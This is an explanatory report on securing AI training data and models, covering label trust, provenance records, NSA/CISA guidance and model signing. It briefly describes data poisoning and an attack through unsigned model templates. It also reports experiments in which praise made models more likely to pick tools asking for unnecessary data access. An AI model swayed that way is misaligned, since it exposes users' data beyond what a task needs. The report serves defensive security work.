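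In a large general training dataset, one bad image usually does little harm, so accepting weakly labelled files is a reasonable default. But the formula treats each file separately, and poisoned files do damage in combination. A few hundred chosen documents can be enough to poison a model, so a developer should also limit how much any one source contributes, and apply stricter checks to small datasets that strongly shape a model's behaviour.

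The NSA is stricter, advising organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there is better infrastructure for establishing trust. That is sensible for a defence contractor, but it would rule out much open research.

When a label concerns permission to use a work, a pipeline should treat a missing label as "no permission found" and honour a refusal unless the developer has good evidence against it. A developer who wrongly honours a refusal loses one file, while wrongly ignoring one can infringe somebody's rights. If a photograph adds one cent of value to a training set, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying the $200 minimum in US statutory damages has an expected cost of two cents, which is more than the photograph is worth. A permissive label from an unknown uploader does little to lower that risk, though another legal basis, such as fair use, may lower it much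 more.

When an agent acts on a label, the weight it gives the label by default should depend on whether the user can undo the result. An agent can open a page on weak evidence about its publisher, if it treats the contents with caution. Before it emails a private photograph or pays a bill, it should verify the recipient or ask the user.

The software around the model should enforce this, because Wang found that models can give praise as much weight as checkable facts. In the same experiments, praise made the two main models more likely to choose a tool that asked for unnecessary access to data, but only by 3 points at most. However, the requests in that test included an explicit statement that the task needed no personal data, so the result may not apply to requests without one.

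### Records that survive a later discovery of fraud

Even a good decision rule will accept some false labels. Suppose a pipeline accepted 50,000 pictures because one camera model had signed them, and the manufacturer later revoked the certificates. If the pipeline stored only the word "real", its developer can't find those pictures again. For the Balakot photograph, a useful record would look like this:

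| What to keep | Example | Use after a fraud comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hash at collection | Hash of the file as the crawler received it | Shows whether the stored copy has changed |
| Source | Page address, image address, time of the visit | Finds everything else from that source |
| Original labels | The publisher's caption, date, credit and licence | Preserves what the publisher stated |
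| Inferred labels | "Worker clearing rubble", with the captioning model's name and version | Lets the developer replace a bad inference |
| Results of checks | Signer, certificate, status, date of the check | Finds files accepted under a revoked certificate |
| Uses | Dataset versions and training runs | Finds the models affected |

The original and inferred labels need separate fields. If a captioning model's output overwrites the publisher's caption, nobody can later tell which was wrong.

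The NSA, CISA and their partners published data security guidance on May 22, 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance asks organisations to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and to sign each dataset when they receive it. Whoever changes the data later should sign the new version. A signed, append-only database should record every change, so that no single person can secretly rewrite the history. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the data.

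The guidance calls for storing each permanently cropped or resized picture as a new entry, which could be expensive for a collection of a billion images. Keeping the original and a record of the edit would often be enough. An append-only database also makes it harder to withdraw a source, and the guidance acknowledges that organisations may have to delete old material. One solution is to delete the picture but keep its hash and a note of the withdrawal, which also lets the pipeline recognise the same file if it comes back.

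Removing a source from a trained model is much harder. The developer can retrain without it, or return to a copy of the model saved before training reached that source. But developers usually shuffle their data, so a large source will have influenced even the early copies. Outsiders often can't tell which models a bad source reached, because few publishers declare their training data or the models they built on. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face have a declared base model.

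### Signed datasets and models

Signing a model lets users check that they received the files its publisher released. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers a list of the hashes of all files in the release.

A signed statement can cover more than the files' integrity. CoSAI distinguishes between claims about the process and materials used to make a model and claims about its properties, such as a test score. It says the same approach can work for datasets once the software is ready. But it goes too far in stating that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence", because a company can correctly sign a model it trained carelessly.

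The signature also protects only the parts of a release it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications (2026)* notes that publishers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings that affect how it runs. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack studied in the paper, but this practice is rare on open model hubs.

Many people run a compressed version of a model, often made by a third party, instead of the signed files. The compressed version stores each weight with fewer bits. A user could check such a copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded enough information to do this under their protocol. The file format has no field for the software environment, which can change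 the result. In a trial on four repositories, supplying the missing settings reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, so better records would let users check many more of these copies.

Checking a file's hash can add very little time to a download. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed downloads of a 140 GB file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the 37-minute download. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file again. The test used a single machine and did not time the signature check.

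A system that only warns about a failed check will still run the model. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, a platform for running models, therefore includes a strict mode that blocks the model if the signature is wrong, missing or impossible to check. Blocking on a missing signature matters because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. Strict mode would also let that attacker keep the service from starting, a risk Kliukovkin accepts. Users also need to specify which version they expect, since an outdated release may still have a valid signature.

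Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF reports work with Google's Kaggle to build signing into uploads. The broadest measurements are older: *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries (2024)* found that in 2023 publishers had signed about 0.1% of changes to models on Hugging Face, and only 23.9% of those signatures were valid. The signing rate was 97.1% on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures.

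These figures predate OpenSSF's format, so they don't show how many models are signed today, but they suggest that requiring signatures works far better than inviting them. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid, however. The rest failed mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys, so a user who enforced signatures strictly would have rejected a great deal of legitimate software. For AI models, Kliukovkin found that as of July 2026 producers had begun to sign their releases, but operators still had to set up checks by hand for models downloaded from ordinary storage.
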